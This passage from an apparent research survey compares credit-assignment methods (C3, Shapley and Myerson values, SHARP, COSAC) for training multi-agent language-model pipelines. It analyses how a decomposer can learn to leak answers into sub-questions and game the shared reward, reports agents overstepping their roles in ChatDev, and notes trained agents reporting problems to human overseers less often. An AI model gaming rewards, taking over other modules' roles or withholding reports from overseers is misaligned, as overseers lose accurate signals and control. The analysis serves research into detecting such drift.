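To test how accurate the credit was, Chen and colleagues used the Reasoner and the Actor from their three-module chain, again without further training, and had the Actor give the final answer. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they sampled four plans and completed the run four times from each plan. They used 400 of the problems to train a critic that read the problem and a plan and predicted the plan's average reward, and kept the other 100 for the test.

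For the test problems, they ran every plan another 16 times and used the average rewards as a reference. They then compared each method's ranking of the four plans with the reference using a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 on average for unrelated ones. C3 scored 0.69 with its four continuations per plan, and the critic scored 0.29. The reference is noisy, and a second set of 16 runs per plan agreed with it at only 0.73, so C3 scored close to the highest this test could be expected to show. These averages leave out problems where a method or the reference rated all four plans equally, as happens when every run succeeds or every run fails.

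The critic in this test was a small text encoder with few training examples. Giving it up to four times as many rollouts did not close the gap, but a critic built from a large language model might do better. The small critic needed no new runs to score a plan, whereas C3 needed 16 for every set of four plans. The result supports running the alternatives when a trainer has enough compute.

### Training with C3

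Chen and colleagues then trained the Reasoner and the Actor, which shared one set of weights, on 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared C3 with MAGRPO, which gives both agents the same advantage, and with MAPPO, which uses a central critic. Each method generated eight final answers per problem. MAGRPO and MAPPO did so in eight separate runs, while C3 sampled two plans and then four solutions to each plan.

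This arrangement lets C3 use each final score twice. It credits the Reasoner by comparing the average score of one plan's four solutions with the other plan's average. It credits the Actor by comparing each solution's score with the scores of the three others written for the same plan. The Actor therefore gets no extra credit for receiving a good plan, which removes the mismatch that Ziems and colleagues accepted when they grouped a solver's calls from different runs.

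With each message limited to 512 tokens, accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs, was:

| Method | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | CMATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 3.3 | 95.3 | 92.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 5.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 |
| C3 | 82.8 | 8.0 | 96.3 | 93.4 |

C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.3 points on MATH500, with a 95% interval of 7.5 to 9.1. Its other leads over MAGRPO were too small to distinguish from chance. CMATH and GSM8K left little room for improvement, and AIME 2025 has only 30 problems. C3 also did best on MATH500 when Chen and colleagues added a Verifier to the team.

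C3's advantage shrank when messages could run to 2,048 tokens. The untrained team scored 88.5% on MATH500, and training raised this to 89.5% with C3 and 88.9% with MAPPO. MAGRPO reached 89.0% partway through training but collapsed to 1.9% by the end. C3 gained more on AMC23, where it scored 81.1%, compared with 78.3% for MAPPO and 75.8% before training. Chen and colleagues trained only one model per method with the longer limit, so these smaller differences could partly reflect luck.

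The untrained team with 2,048 tokens thus outscored every trained team with 512. The short limit was probably holding accuracy down, and much of C3's large gain may have come from learning to work within it. A team could do this by writing more briefly, or by having the Reasoner do part of the calculation in its own message, which leaves the Actor less to fit into 512 tokens. The second method would be role absorption, and C3 would correctly reward it for raising accuracy.

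None of these experiments measured role fidelity, so we don't know whether this happened. The COMA benchmarks measured only wins and rewards, and their agents had no assigned roles. Chen and colleagues came closest by measuring what they call influence, which is how much knowing the plan a pipeline received helps predict its later output. A value near zero would indicate that the Actor ignores the Reasoner. But an Actor that merely copied a different answer out of each plan would score high, and they measured influence only in models they had not trained.

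## Shapley values: credit averaged over teams

When two readers both find the answer, a difference reward gives neither of them credit. The Shapley value avoids this by also counting what each module adds to smaller teams. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in the early 1950s for dividing a group's earnings.

Imagine assembling the team one module at a time and crediting each module with the rise in the score when it joins. A module's Shapley value is its average credit over all the orders in which the team could assemble:

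$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{o} \Big( v(B_o \text{ with } i) - v(B_o) \Big).$$

The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $o$ in which the $n$ modules of the full team $N$ can join. The team $B_o$ contains the modules that join before $i$ in order $o$, and $v(S)$ is the score of a team $S$. A difference reward that removes module $i$ uses only the orders in which $i$ joins last.

The Shapley value satisfies four axioms. The credits add up to the full team's score (efficiency). Two modules that add the same amount to every team get the same credit (symmetry), and a module that never adds anything gets none (the null-player property). If the score is the sum of two parts, such as marks for accuracy and for clarity, a module's credit is the sum of its credits for the parts (additivity). *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that no other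 way of dividing the score satisfies all four.

Efficiency holds because, in any order, the rises add up to the full team's score minus the score with no modules. The score with no modules is often 0. If it isn't, the credits add up to the team's improvement over it.

### An example with three modules

Three search modules pass what they find to a fixed program that answers questions. Modules A and B search the same encyclopedia, which contains the answers to 60% of the questions. Module C searches a statistics database, which contains the answers to a different 30%. The score is the share of questions answered correctly.

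| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The difference rewards are 0 for A, 0 for B and 0.3 for C, which leaves 0.6 of the team's score of 0.9 uncredited. Shapley values divide that 0.6 equally between the two encyclopedia searches, giving each 0.3. When two modules are both necessary, difference rewards count the score twice by crediting all of it to each module, whereas Shapley values credit each with half.

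Difference rewards are more useful than Shapley values for deciding which one module to drop. Shapley values make A and C look equally useful, but the difference rewards show that removing A leaves the team's score unchanged, while removing C lowers it by 0.3.

### Teams that cannot run

Every team in the example could run because the answering program was always present. In most pipelines, some teams can't run, such as a chain without its last module, which gives no answer. The formula still requires a score for these teams, so the designer has to choose one.

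Suppose a search module and a writer together answer 90% of questions correctly. The writer alone answers 40% correctly from memory. The search module alone produces passages but no answer, so its score could be 0. If the designer adds a simple program that copies the most likely phrase from the top passage, the search module's score might instead be 60%.

| Score of the search module alone | Search module's credit | Writer's credit |
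|---|---|---|
| 0, because there is no answer | (0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.25 | (0.4 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.65 |
| 0.6, using the copying program | (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55 | (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35 |

Both choices are reasonable. With a score of 0, the writer gets credit for making an answer possible, while with 0.6 it gets credit only for improving on a simple substitute. The choice changes which module gets the most credit, even though the pipeline behaves identically in both rows.

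Averaging over teams also loses an advantage of difference rewards, which rise only if the team's reward does. A module's Shapley value can rise just because the module does better in smaller teams. Suppose the search module alone scores 0, and training raises the writer's success without search from 40% to 80% but lowers the two modules' success together from 90% to 80%. The writer's credit rises from 0.65 to 0.80, even though the pipeline gets worse.

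*HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a score of 0 to teams that cannot run. Its pipeline uses seven agents to trade shares. Three analysts study news, prices and company accounts, three other agents turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader decides what to do. To run, a team needs the trader, at least one analyst and a path of messages between them, so only 49 of the 128 possible teams can run. The score for these teams is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of the returns.

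The zeros alone can determine most of the credit. If all 49 teams had a Sharpe ratio of 1, so that the choice of analysts made no difference, the trader would still get $9/14$, or 64%, of the credit, and each of the other six agents would get about 6%. In a losing week with a ratio of $-1$ for all 49 teams, the trader would get 64% of the blame. HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest Shapley value, so it would rewrite the trader's prompt after such a week even if bad analyses had caused the loss.

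With these rewrites, the system did better than a version with fixed prompts on all four stocks tested, in both a rising and a falling market. On Meta shares in late 2024, it returned 13.7%, compared with 4.4% for the fixed-prompt version. However, Xia and colleagues did not compare it with a system that rewrote the prompt of a randomly chosen agent, so the gain may have come from the rewriting rather than the credit.

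### Networks and the Myerson value

In 1977, the economist Roger Myerson extended the Shapley value to players connected by a network. Modules that cannot exchange messages, either directly or through other members of their team, cannot combine their work. The team's value is therefore the sum of the values of its connected parts:

$$v_g(S) = \sum_{C \in S/g} v(C),$$

where $S/g$ is the set of connected parts into which the network $g$ divides the team $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value calculated with $v_g$ in place of $v$. In a chain of a planner, a search module and a writer, the planner and the writer have no connection without the search module. Their team is therefore worth what the planner earns alone plus what the writer earns alone.

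This gives a principled score to teams that the network splits into disconnected parts. The designer still has to choose the score for a connected team that lacks the writer, such as the planner and the search module.

### How much the definition matters

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, measured how credits change with the definition of an absent agent. They object to giving a score of 0 to every team that cannot run, because this may confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. On PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, they compared removing an agent with keeping its role but swapping its language model. In teams where an orchestrator directed the other agents, removal concentrated the credit on a few agents, with an evenness of 0.58 on a scale where 1 means every agent's credit is the same size. Swapping models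 gave an evenness of 0.93.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask a language model how the team would have done without the agent. On PlanCraft, these estimates disagreed with actual runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed. A stronger model did not reliably give better estimates.

The best definition depends on how the designer plans to use the credits. Lu and colleagues used them to choose which agent's prompt to improve. Choosing by HiveMind's method, which removes agents, gave an average success rate of 44.2% across the benchmarks. When they instead calculated Shapley values from the effect of giving agents improved prompts, the rate was 49.1%.

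The choice between the Shapley value and simpler averages often mattered less. Shapley and Myerson values ranked the agents in much the same order. Leaving out one agent at a time also gave a similar ranking on average, and its rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.66 to 0.82. The correlation fell to between 0.10 and 0.50 on WorkBench, a set of office tasks on which two of the five agents had the same role. There, leaving out one agent at a time gave most agents almost no credit, while the Shapley values still included what they added to smaller teams.

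The designer also has to choose which score to divide among the agents. In a medical consultation system, Lu and colleagues found that replacing the model behind the specialist agents slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised an ethics score by 0.06. The original model would therefore get positive credit for accuracy and negative credit for ethics. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* proposes subtracting each agent's running cost before dividing the score, so an expensive agent gets less credit than a cheaper one that does the same work.

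Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, raise a more basic objection. A list of agents does not determine a score, because the same agents can do well or badly depending on the order they act in and who reads whose messages. Their method therefore uses the record of a single run rather than partial teams. A language model traces each part of the final answer back through that record to the messages it came from. If one agent supplied a fact and another used it to write the answer, each gets half the credit. An agent that only rephrased the fact in a note the answer did not need gets nothing.

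On a medical workflow with three agents, the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.81 with the one from running every team. However, the record shows only which agent supplied a fact, not whether another agent would have supplied it if the first had not. Jiang and colleagues also found agents that contributed little to the content of the answer but caused large failures when disturbed.

### Shapley values in training

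Researchers first trained agents with Shapley values in games and simulations. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) applied the formula to the team's expected future reward. An exact calculation would have required considering every team an agent could join, so the method used an approximation. Shapley Counterfactual Credits followed in 2021. SHAQ (2022) brought Shapley values into Q-learning, which trains agents to predict the future reward of each action.

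Ding, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, argue that training on Shapley credit alone is unstable because an agent whose contribution is hard to estimate may go unrewarded for a long time. Their method, HIS, is modelled on a salary with a bonus. It divides half of the team's reward equally and the other half by Shapley value:

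$$x_i = \frac{v(N)}{2n} + \frac{\phi_i}{2}.$$

These amounts still add up to the team's reward, but an agent that does nothing now receives a share. If one agent earns 10 alone and its partner adds nothing, the division is 7.5 and 2.5. The example also contradicts the paper's theorem that no group of agents could earn more by leaving the team, provided agents add at least as much to larger teams as to smaller ones. This game meets that condition, yet the productive agent would earn 10 by leaving. The proof uses a different equal share for each group from the one the agents receive.

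During training, HIS updates each agent to increase both the team's expected reward and the agent's own estimated Shapley credit. It estimates that credit by sampling a few teams (only two or three in some experiments) and using a critic to predict each team's reward with the actions of agents outside that team masked. The critic learns from runs in which every agent acted, so its predictions for partial teams are extrapolations.

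Ding and colleagues tested HIS on 21 tasks: 3 simple particle games, 9 tasks for a pair of robot hands and 9 in which each agent controls some of a simulated robot's joints. They report that it did best on all 21, over five random seeds, against methods that included several with shared reward. They published learning curves but no table of final scores. In three tasks, HIS also outperformed versions with only shared reward or only Shapley credit. It was sensitive to how it estimated the credit, though. A version that used the agents' current actions instead of stored ones failed to learn any of the three.

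### SHARP's worker credit

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies the idea to language models in a system called SHARP. A planner hands subtasks to workers that browse the web or run Python code. The planner and workers are all the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with different prompts. Each worker's reward gives equal weight to the shared terminal reward and the worker's own credit, then adds a small bonus for valid tool calls. The planner's credit depends on the average of its workers' positive credits.

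Despite the full name, Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy, a worker's credit is not a Shapley average. It is one difference:

$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m}),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the terminal reward of the run and $R(\tau^{\setminus m})$ is the reward after the trainer masks worker $m$'s contribution and keeps everyone else. The paper calls this an approximation to the Shapley value, but it is a difference reward.

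Masking one worker's reply while keeping the other messages can hide that worker's contribution. Suppose one worker finds that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, and the planner then asks a second worker, "Who was president of France in 1889?" If the trainer masks only the first reply, the second subtask still contains the year, so the answer stays correct and the first worker gets no credit.

SHARP was trained on 5,975 MuSiQue questions. The table compares it with a single agent trained by GRPO and with MATPO, which has a similar planner and workers but gives them only a shared reward. The other three benchmarks test web browsing and research on questions outside the training set.

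| System | MuSiQue | GAIA-text | WebWalkerQA | FRAMES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and workers, untrained | 38.23 | 27.53 | 7.42 | 32.18 | 26.34 |
| One agent, GRPO | 45.93 | 27.97 | 7.47 | 30.20 | 27.89 |
| MATPO | 47.00 | 31.65 | 7.47 | 37.10 | 30.81 |
| SHARP | 50.76 | 33.70 | 8.50 | 37.29 | 32.56 |

SHARP had the highest score on every benchmark, though its lead over MATPO on FRAMES was negligible. Its largest lead was 3.76 points on MuSiQue, but that test had only 200 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. Crediting only the workers raised the MuSiQue score to 48.00, and crediting only the planner raised it to 47.60. Most of the gain therefore appeared only when both received credit, but differences of one or two questions are weak evidence for any explanation.

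The paper also classifies the workers by their credit. The share with positive credit, labelled useful, was 12.96% with SHARP and 11.03% in a comparison system. The share with negative credit, labelled harmful, was 4.40% with SHARP and 5.48% in the comparison system. These improvements are small, and they are on the same measure that SHARP trained the workers to increase.

About 83% of SHARP's sub-agents had zero credit, which the paper takes as a sign that much tool use may be redundant. Some of it surely is, but a sub-agent can also get zero credit because another one found the same fact, or because the question was too hard for the team with or without its help. In a run that ends in a wrong answer, no sub-agent can get positive credit, however good its research.

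Mistakes by the answer checker also distort the credit. In one of the paper's examples of a harmful sub-agent, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker reported that Thomas Jefferson was governor and that formal parties did not yet exist, so the planner answered that there was no formal party. With the worker's report masked, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which evidently matched the benchmark's expected answer, so the worker lost credit even though its research was accurate.

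### A proposal for full Shapley credit

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using the actual Shapley formula to train teams of language models. They present no experiments and leave testing the idea to future work.

To score a partial team, their method replays the original run up to the first turn of an absent agent. From there, the remaining agents write new messages, and a fixed baseline, which could be a blank message or a frozen model, stands in for the absent agents. This avoids SHARP's problem with the year 1889, because the planner would write its second subtask without seeing the first worker's answer.

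The method then divides each agent's credit among its messages. A judge, which could be another language model, labels each message $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ according to whether it furthered the agent's overall contribution. A message gets an equal share of the credit, adjusted by how far its label is from the agent's average:

$$r_{i,t} = \phi_i \left( \frac{1}{k_i} + \lambda\,(s_{i,t} - \bar{s}_i) \right).$$

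Here $k_i$ is the number of messages agent $i$ wrote, $s_{i,t}$ is the label of the message at step $t$, $\bar{s}_i$ is the agent's average label, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustment. If an agent has a credit of 0.3, its messages are labelled 1, 0 and 0, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the three messages get 0.20, 0.05 and 0.05. A mistaken label changes how an agent's credit is divided among its messages but not the agent's total credit.

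When a run fails, the total credit to divide is zero, so dividing it does little to identify who was at fault. For these runs, the proposal is to find the first message that led the team into error and train the agent that sent it to prefer a better alternative. Agents can still receive credit for later attempts to repair the mistake.

Two of the paper's guarantees are too strong. It states that the agents' credits always add up to the terminal reward, but this holds only if the all-baseline team scores 0. If the baseline is a frozen model that can answer the question alone, the credits for a correct answer add up to 0. The paper also claims that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit, but symmetry requires that two agents with identical contributions get equal credit. In the example with three search modules, B duplicates A and earns 0.3, half of what A would earn without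 B.

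## Does credit for contribution keep a module in its role?

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang and colleagues expect Shapley credit to keep roles separate. In their running example, a Planner proposes steps, a Database agent writes queries and an Analyst interprets the results. They argue that the Planner would earn credit by making good queries possible, not by reproducing the Database agent's work. If they are right, a designer could prevent role absorption just by dividing the reward properly. But a short argument suggests that this won't work in general, with Shapley values or either of the other two methods.

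### The argument

Difference rewards, counterfactual baselines and Shapley values all reward a module for its effect on the team's reward. Role absorption can raise the team's reward, so all three methods can reward it.

The premise about the methods holds exactly for difference rewards and counterfactual baselines, because they subtract a term that does not depend on the module's own action. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) calls such a reward factored, meaning that it ranks the module's possible actions in the same order as the team's reward does when the other modules' actions are held fixed. In a pipeline, where later modules respond to earlier ones, the module's expected reward after those responses still ranks its actions in the same order as the team's expected reward does.

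Shapley values match the premise less closely, because a module in a team of $n$ joins last in only $1/n$ of the possible orders. The rest of its credit comes from joining smaller teams, where absorption might help more, help less or do harm.

The decomposer that Cao and colleagues trained supports the other premise, that absorption can raise the reward, because it raised accuracy by planting answers for a weak solver. Absorption doesn't always raise the reward, since planting answers would gain nothing if the solver already answered every sub-question correctly.

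None of the three formulas refers to the role. If a designer rewrote the decomposer's job description to allow answering, and the modules kept writing the same text, every credit would stay the same.

### A decomposer that leaks answers

An invented example shows how much credit each method gives. A decomposer splits questions for a solver. It can be honest and write abstract sub-questions, or it can leak by writing the answer into them, in which case the solver copies it. The solver's default is a short program that copies any name it finds in the last sub-question. The decomposer's default is the original question, passed on unchanged. The table gives the share of questions each team answers correctly.

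| Team | Honest decomposer | Leaking decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposer and solver | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Solver alone | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Decomposer and copying program | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neither module | 0 | 0 |

The decomposer's difference reward is the full team's score minus the score the solver gets on its own. It is $0.30 - 0.10 = 0.20$ for an honest decomposer and $0.55 - 0.10 = 0.45$ for a leaking one. Leaking therefore raises the decomposer's reward by 0.25, the same amount by which it raises the team's score.

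For a COMA-style counterfactual baseline, suppose the decomposer currently leaks 20% of the time. The baseline is its average result,

$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times 0.55 = 0.35,$$

so leaking has an advantage of $+0.20$ and honesty has an advantage of $-0.05$. Training makes leaking more common. Once the decomposer leaks 80% of the time, the baseline is 0.50, and the advantages are $+0.05$ and $-0.20$. The gap between them is still 0.25, so the pressure towards leaking continues until the decomposer hardly ever writes an honest sub-question.

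With two modules, a Shapley value is the average of what a module adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second. The decomposer's value is

$$\frac{0 + 0.20}{2} = 0.10 \text{ if honest}, \qquad \frac{0.50 + 0.45}{2} = 0.475 \text{ if leaking}.$$

The solver's credit falls from $(0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20$ to $(0.10 + 0.05)/2 = 0.075$. The decomposer's credit therefore rises by 0.375, which is more than the team's gain because it includes the credit the solver lost.

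That last result depends on how the designer values partial teams. If a team with no solver counts as unable to answer and scores 0, the leaking decomposer's value is $(0 + 0.45)/2 = 0.225$, an increase of only 0.125. The solver's value also rises, from 0.20 to $(0.10 + 0.55)/2 = 0.325$, although it only copies. Leaking increases the decomposer's credit under either choice, but the designer can detect the problem from the solver's credit only with the copying program.

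The size of these increases affects how fast the decomposer learns to leak. If a single weight sets the log-odds of leaking, the gradient at a leak rate of 20% is $0.2 \times 0.8$ times the difference in credit between leaking and not leaking. The gradient is 0.04 for shared reward, the difference reward and the counterfactual baseline, 0.06 for the Shapley value with the copying program and 0.02 for the Shapley value without it. If the trainer divides credits by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, these gradients differ much less in size, but all of them still increase leaking.

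More accurate credit can make the leak easier to learn. Suppose a trainer compares one honest run with one leaking run. The honest run scores higher in $0.30 \times 0.45$, or 13.5%, of these pairs, and these cases push the decomposer back towards its role. If the trainer instead finishes the run 16 times from each message and compares the averages, the honest message has the higher average only about 5% of the time.

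COSAC, Deshmukh and colleagues' method for modules that act in a fixed order, would give the same result. It fits a model in which each module's action adds its own amount to the reward. A module's credit is the direct effect of its own action plus the indirect effect of the changes it causes in later modules' actions. Suppose the model records only whether the decomposer leaked and whether the solver copied. The two always occur together, so the fit would attribute half of the 0.25 gain to each. But the decomposer caused the copying, so it gets credit for both halves, and leaking again has an advantage of $+0.20$. On a set of Python problems, Deshmukh and colleagues report that COSAC reduced regret, the reward a team misses while it is learning, by 61% compared with a method that gives every agent the same credit. This means the team learns faster which actions earn reward, and in this example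 those actions include leaking.

The example also shows where the Planner argument fails. Yang and colleagues reason that copying another agent's work adds almost nothing, but the leaking decomposer correctly answers many questions that the solver would have got wrong. A Planner that looked up figures more reliably than the Database agent would likewise earn credit for the improvement.

### Would idle modules go back to work?

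*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* makes the narrower claim that its method, CCPO, discourages free-riding by giving a redundant module zero credit.

Removing the reward for idling does not by itself reward a module for doing its job. Suppose the solver in the leaking pipeline stopped copying and worked out the sub-questions itself, and this gave the correct final answer 30% of the time. Its difference reward would be $0.30 - 0.50 = -0.20$, compared with $+0.05$ for copying. The trainer would penalise the solver for doing its assigned job, and the penalty would be correct given that the decomposer leaks.

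The claim does hold when the team would score higher if the idle module did its job. This may be true of a reviewer that approves every draft, if a careful review would catch errors and the trainer has too few runs to detect the benefit. Clearer credit would then push the reviewer to start reading the drafts. This is the estimation error described earlier, which counterfactual credit is good at reducing.

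### Could the solver improve enough?

The decomposer gains from leaking only while the solver is weak. A pipeline that leaks scores 0.55 and an honest one scores 0.30 at first, so leaking adds 0.25. If practice raised the honest score to 0.45, leaking would add only 0.10, and at 0.55 it would add nothing. Credit that helped the solver learn might therefore remove the incentive to leak.

Suppose the solver could eventually raise the honest pipeline's score to 0.60. There would then be two stable outcomes: honest sub-questions with a trained solver, scoring 0.60, and leaked answers with a copying solver, scoring 0.55. In either, a module that changed its behaviour alone would lower the score. Training could end in the worse outcome because leaking raises the score immediately, while the solver needs time to improve. As leaks become more common, the solver gets fewer honest sub-questions to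 practise on.

Better credit could change which outcome training reaches. C3 stops lucky sub-questions from obscuring which of the solver's replies were good. If this made the solver learn faster, it might reach 0.55 before leaking took over. But C3 also gives the decomposer a clearer comparison between honest and leaking messages, and that comparison favours leaking from the start. Experiments are needed to show which module would benefit more. Proofs that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged do not settle this, because they concern a single update at the modules' current weights, and noise can lead two long training runs to different outcomes.

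A designer could influence the outcome more directly by first training the solver on honest sub-questions while keeping the decomposer frozen. This works only if the solver can reach 0.55. If a half-billion-parameter model cannot exceed 0.40 on honest sub-questions, leaking will always earn more, however the designer divides the reward.

### When absorption lowers the reward

A different reply is that absorption pays only because the reward leaves out what the designer cares about. If the documents will change after deployment, the trainer could include changed documents in training. Suppose a reader that follows its passages is right 70% of the time whether or not someone has altered them. A reader that answers from memory is right 80% of the time on ordinary questions and never on altered ones. If a share $q$ of the training questions has altered passages, memory earns less when

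$$0.8\,(1 - q) < 0.7,$$

that is, when more than one question in eight has altered passages. Every method in this comparison, including shared reward, would then favour the reader that keeps to its role. The change in the reward does the work here, and better credit only speeds it up. The same remedy would do little for Cao and colleagues' decomposer, which copied its planted names from the passages.

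Absorption may sometimes lower even the ordinary reward. When Cao and colleagues tested different penalties for drifting, the reader pipeline scored 0.34 with no penalty and 0.41 with the weakest one, which also made the reader follow altered passages more often. They suggest that the reader's memory was less reliable than its passages. If so, the terminal reward already favoured the assigned role, but training failed to find the better behaviour, and more accurate credit might correct that failure. However, the difference is only about 12 questions out of 176, and in their main experiment the unpenalised pipeline scored higher, at 0.447 against 0.380.

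#### Running costs

Designers can also charge for computation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, trained a model to design a team for each task by listing the agents, their duties, the size of model each one uses and whose messages each one reads. The reward for a valid design is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{tok}}\, B_{\text{tok}} - \lambda_{\text{str}}\, \Omega_{\text{str}}.$$

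$R_{\text{task}}$ scores the answer, and $B_{\text{tok}}$ is a bonus for using few tokens, with larger models' tokens weighted more heavily. $\Omega_{\text{str}}$ penalises each agent, each connection and the length of the longest chain. To assign credit, the trainer changes one entry in the design, such as replacing a specific duty with a generic one or swapping in a smaller model. It then runs the altered team and applies the difference in reward only to the words that described the changed entry.

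With a reward like this, a specialised duty or a larger model earns credit only if it improves the result by more than the penalty it adds. In the decomposer example, that would discourage leaking only if the penalty for a leaking run exceeded that for an honest one by at least 0.25 in units of reward. This might happen if the large decomposer had to reason at length to find each answer. But writing "Pecos County" takes hardly more tokens than writing "#1", and a solver that copies writes less than one that reasons, so the penalty could just as easily favour leaking.

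A charge for each agent could also remove the solver. If that charge exceeds the 0.05 the solver adds to the leaking pipeline, the best design is a leaking decomposer with the copying program. This spares the designer a redundant module but does not restore the solver's role.

Time pressure favours a division of labour more reliably, at least when modules can work in parallel. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to play a chief executive and up to eight specialists that the executive hires. All the agents share the same weights and advantage, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Each training run has a time limit, so agents that divide the work well can earn more before it expires. During reinforcement learning, the average score on 16 test benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's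 work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share of opening plans with separate building, testing and reviewing stages rose from 22% to 49%.

Agents can therefore learn to divide work without individual credit when the reward makes it worthwhile. But the executive writes the job descriptions during the run, so the agents were learning their own division of labour rather than keeping to one that a designer had chosen. In two of three safety tests, they also reported problems to human overseers less often as training went on, although they still refused almost every harmful request. Training never rewarded such reports, and Zarov and colleagues suspect that this caused the decline, but they did not test that explanation.

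#### Overstepping in untrained teams

Agents also do each other's jobs without any training on a shared reward, and this often seems to make results worse. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatDev, the simulated software company, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in every role. In a typical case, a code reviewer whose job was only to comment rewrote the program itself. Tasks in which some agent overstepped its role scored 20.75% lower for quality and took 86.24% longer. Difficult tasks might cause both overstepping and poor results, so this comparison alone does not show that one caused the other.

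The researchers also tested an intervention in which a small detector reads the model's internal activations as it writes, estimates the probability that the agent is overstepping, and strengthens the effect of the role instructions in proportion. On 1,200 software tasks, the number of outputs that overstepped fell from 987 to 132, average quality rose from 0.755 to 0.838, and average time per task fell from 341 to 211 seconds. The intervention may also have improved the agents' work in other ways, because it strengthens everything in the role instructions. Keeping the strengthening at its maximum throughout further reduced the share of tasks with overstepping, from 7.75% to 5.92%, but lowered quality to 0.821.

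If overstepping lowers the reward, counterfactual credit will discourage it, and the argument against these methods does not apply. For example, reward-based training would tend to correct an untrained reviewer that rewrites code badly. But the overstepping that remains after long training is more likely to be the kind that raises the reward, as with the decomposer's planted names.

### The missing experiment

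Both of Cao and colleagues' pipelines drifted even though their training subtracted a group baseline. For the decomposer, which acts first, that baseline is close to a counterfactual one. Each of the four runs in a group has a different set of sub-questions and continues to a final answer, so their average reward estimates what the decomposer's usual messages would have earned. C3 would compare the same kinds of messages, with more runs for each.

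That is suggestive, but it does not test credit for each module. Cao and colleagues never calculated a module's reward by running the pipeline with that module removed or replaced, and the comparison is noisy because it uses one run per message. A solver that learned from its own credit might also have improved enough to change the decomposer's incentive.

No published study appears to have trained a pipeline with counterfactual credit and then measured role fidelity. Removing CCPO's Thinker tested only whether its text was useful, and the C3 and SHARP studies did not measure role fidelity either. According to *Who Deserves the Reward?*, SHARP's planner has only delegation tools, and each worker has only the tools for its own job. The planner therefore can't search the web itself, whatever credit it receives, but it could still write an answer from memory into a subtask.

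*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) comes closer, because it trains groups of language models with Shapley credit and examines what individual members contribute. In its audit task, members submit claims about a set of documents. If two members report the same true finding, Shapley credit divides the reward between them, and each wrong claim counts against the member that made it. The study measures how many claims the groups make and how many are correct. A member could do well on both measures while doing work that a designer had assigned to another member.

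Cao and colleagues' decomposer pipeline would suit the missing experiment because shared reward is already known to cause drift there. One version would repeat their training. Others would each use difference rewards, C3's comparison or Shapley values, with the partial teams defined in advance. Another would use shared reward with as many extra runs as the counterfactual methods require, to show whether any benefit came from more computation. A final version, with Cao and colleagues' penalty on drift, would confirm that the probes can detect a decomposer that keeps to its role.

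At regular intervals, the researchers would measure four things:

- the accuracy of the whole pipeline
- the share of sub-questions that contain an answer
- the accuracy with the copying program in place of the solver
- the solver's accuracy on a fixed set of honest sub-questions, to show whether it is improving at its own job

Existing probes could test whether the decomposer stays in its role. One, which Yang and colleagues used in *Beyond Division of Labor*, counts stated final answers. Removing the role instructions mainly changed the planner's count, since the executor's job was to answer anyway, so a probe of this kind should focus on the planner. It would miss a planner that does the whole calculation but leaves out the final answer. *Mind Your Own Role* instead uses a language model to judge whether an agent's text contains work from another agent's job description, which could catch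 such a case.

If the central argument is right, the share of sub-questions with planted answers should rise under every kind of credit, perhaps sooner with the less noisy kinds. If that share stayed near its starting value of 0.14 while accuracy climbed to 0.55 or more, the argument's prediction would be wrong, and training with better credit would have reached the honest outcome. If both stayed low, the result would show only that the method had failed to learn. Repeating the experiment with a much stronger solver, which would benefit little from planted answers, would show whether any remaining drift came from badly estimated credit. Cao and colleagues' runs took about four hours each on one GPU, so 30 runs would take about 120 GPU-hours, plus the time for the counterfactual runs.

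### Low credit as a warning sign

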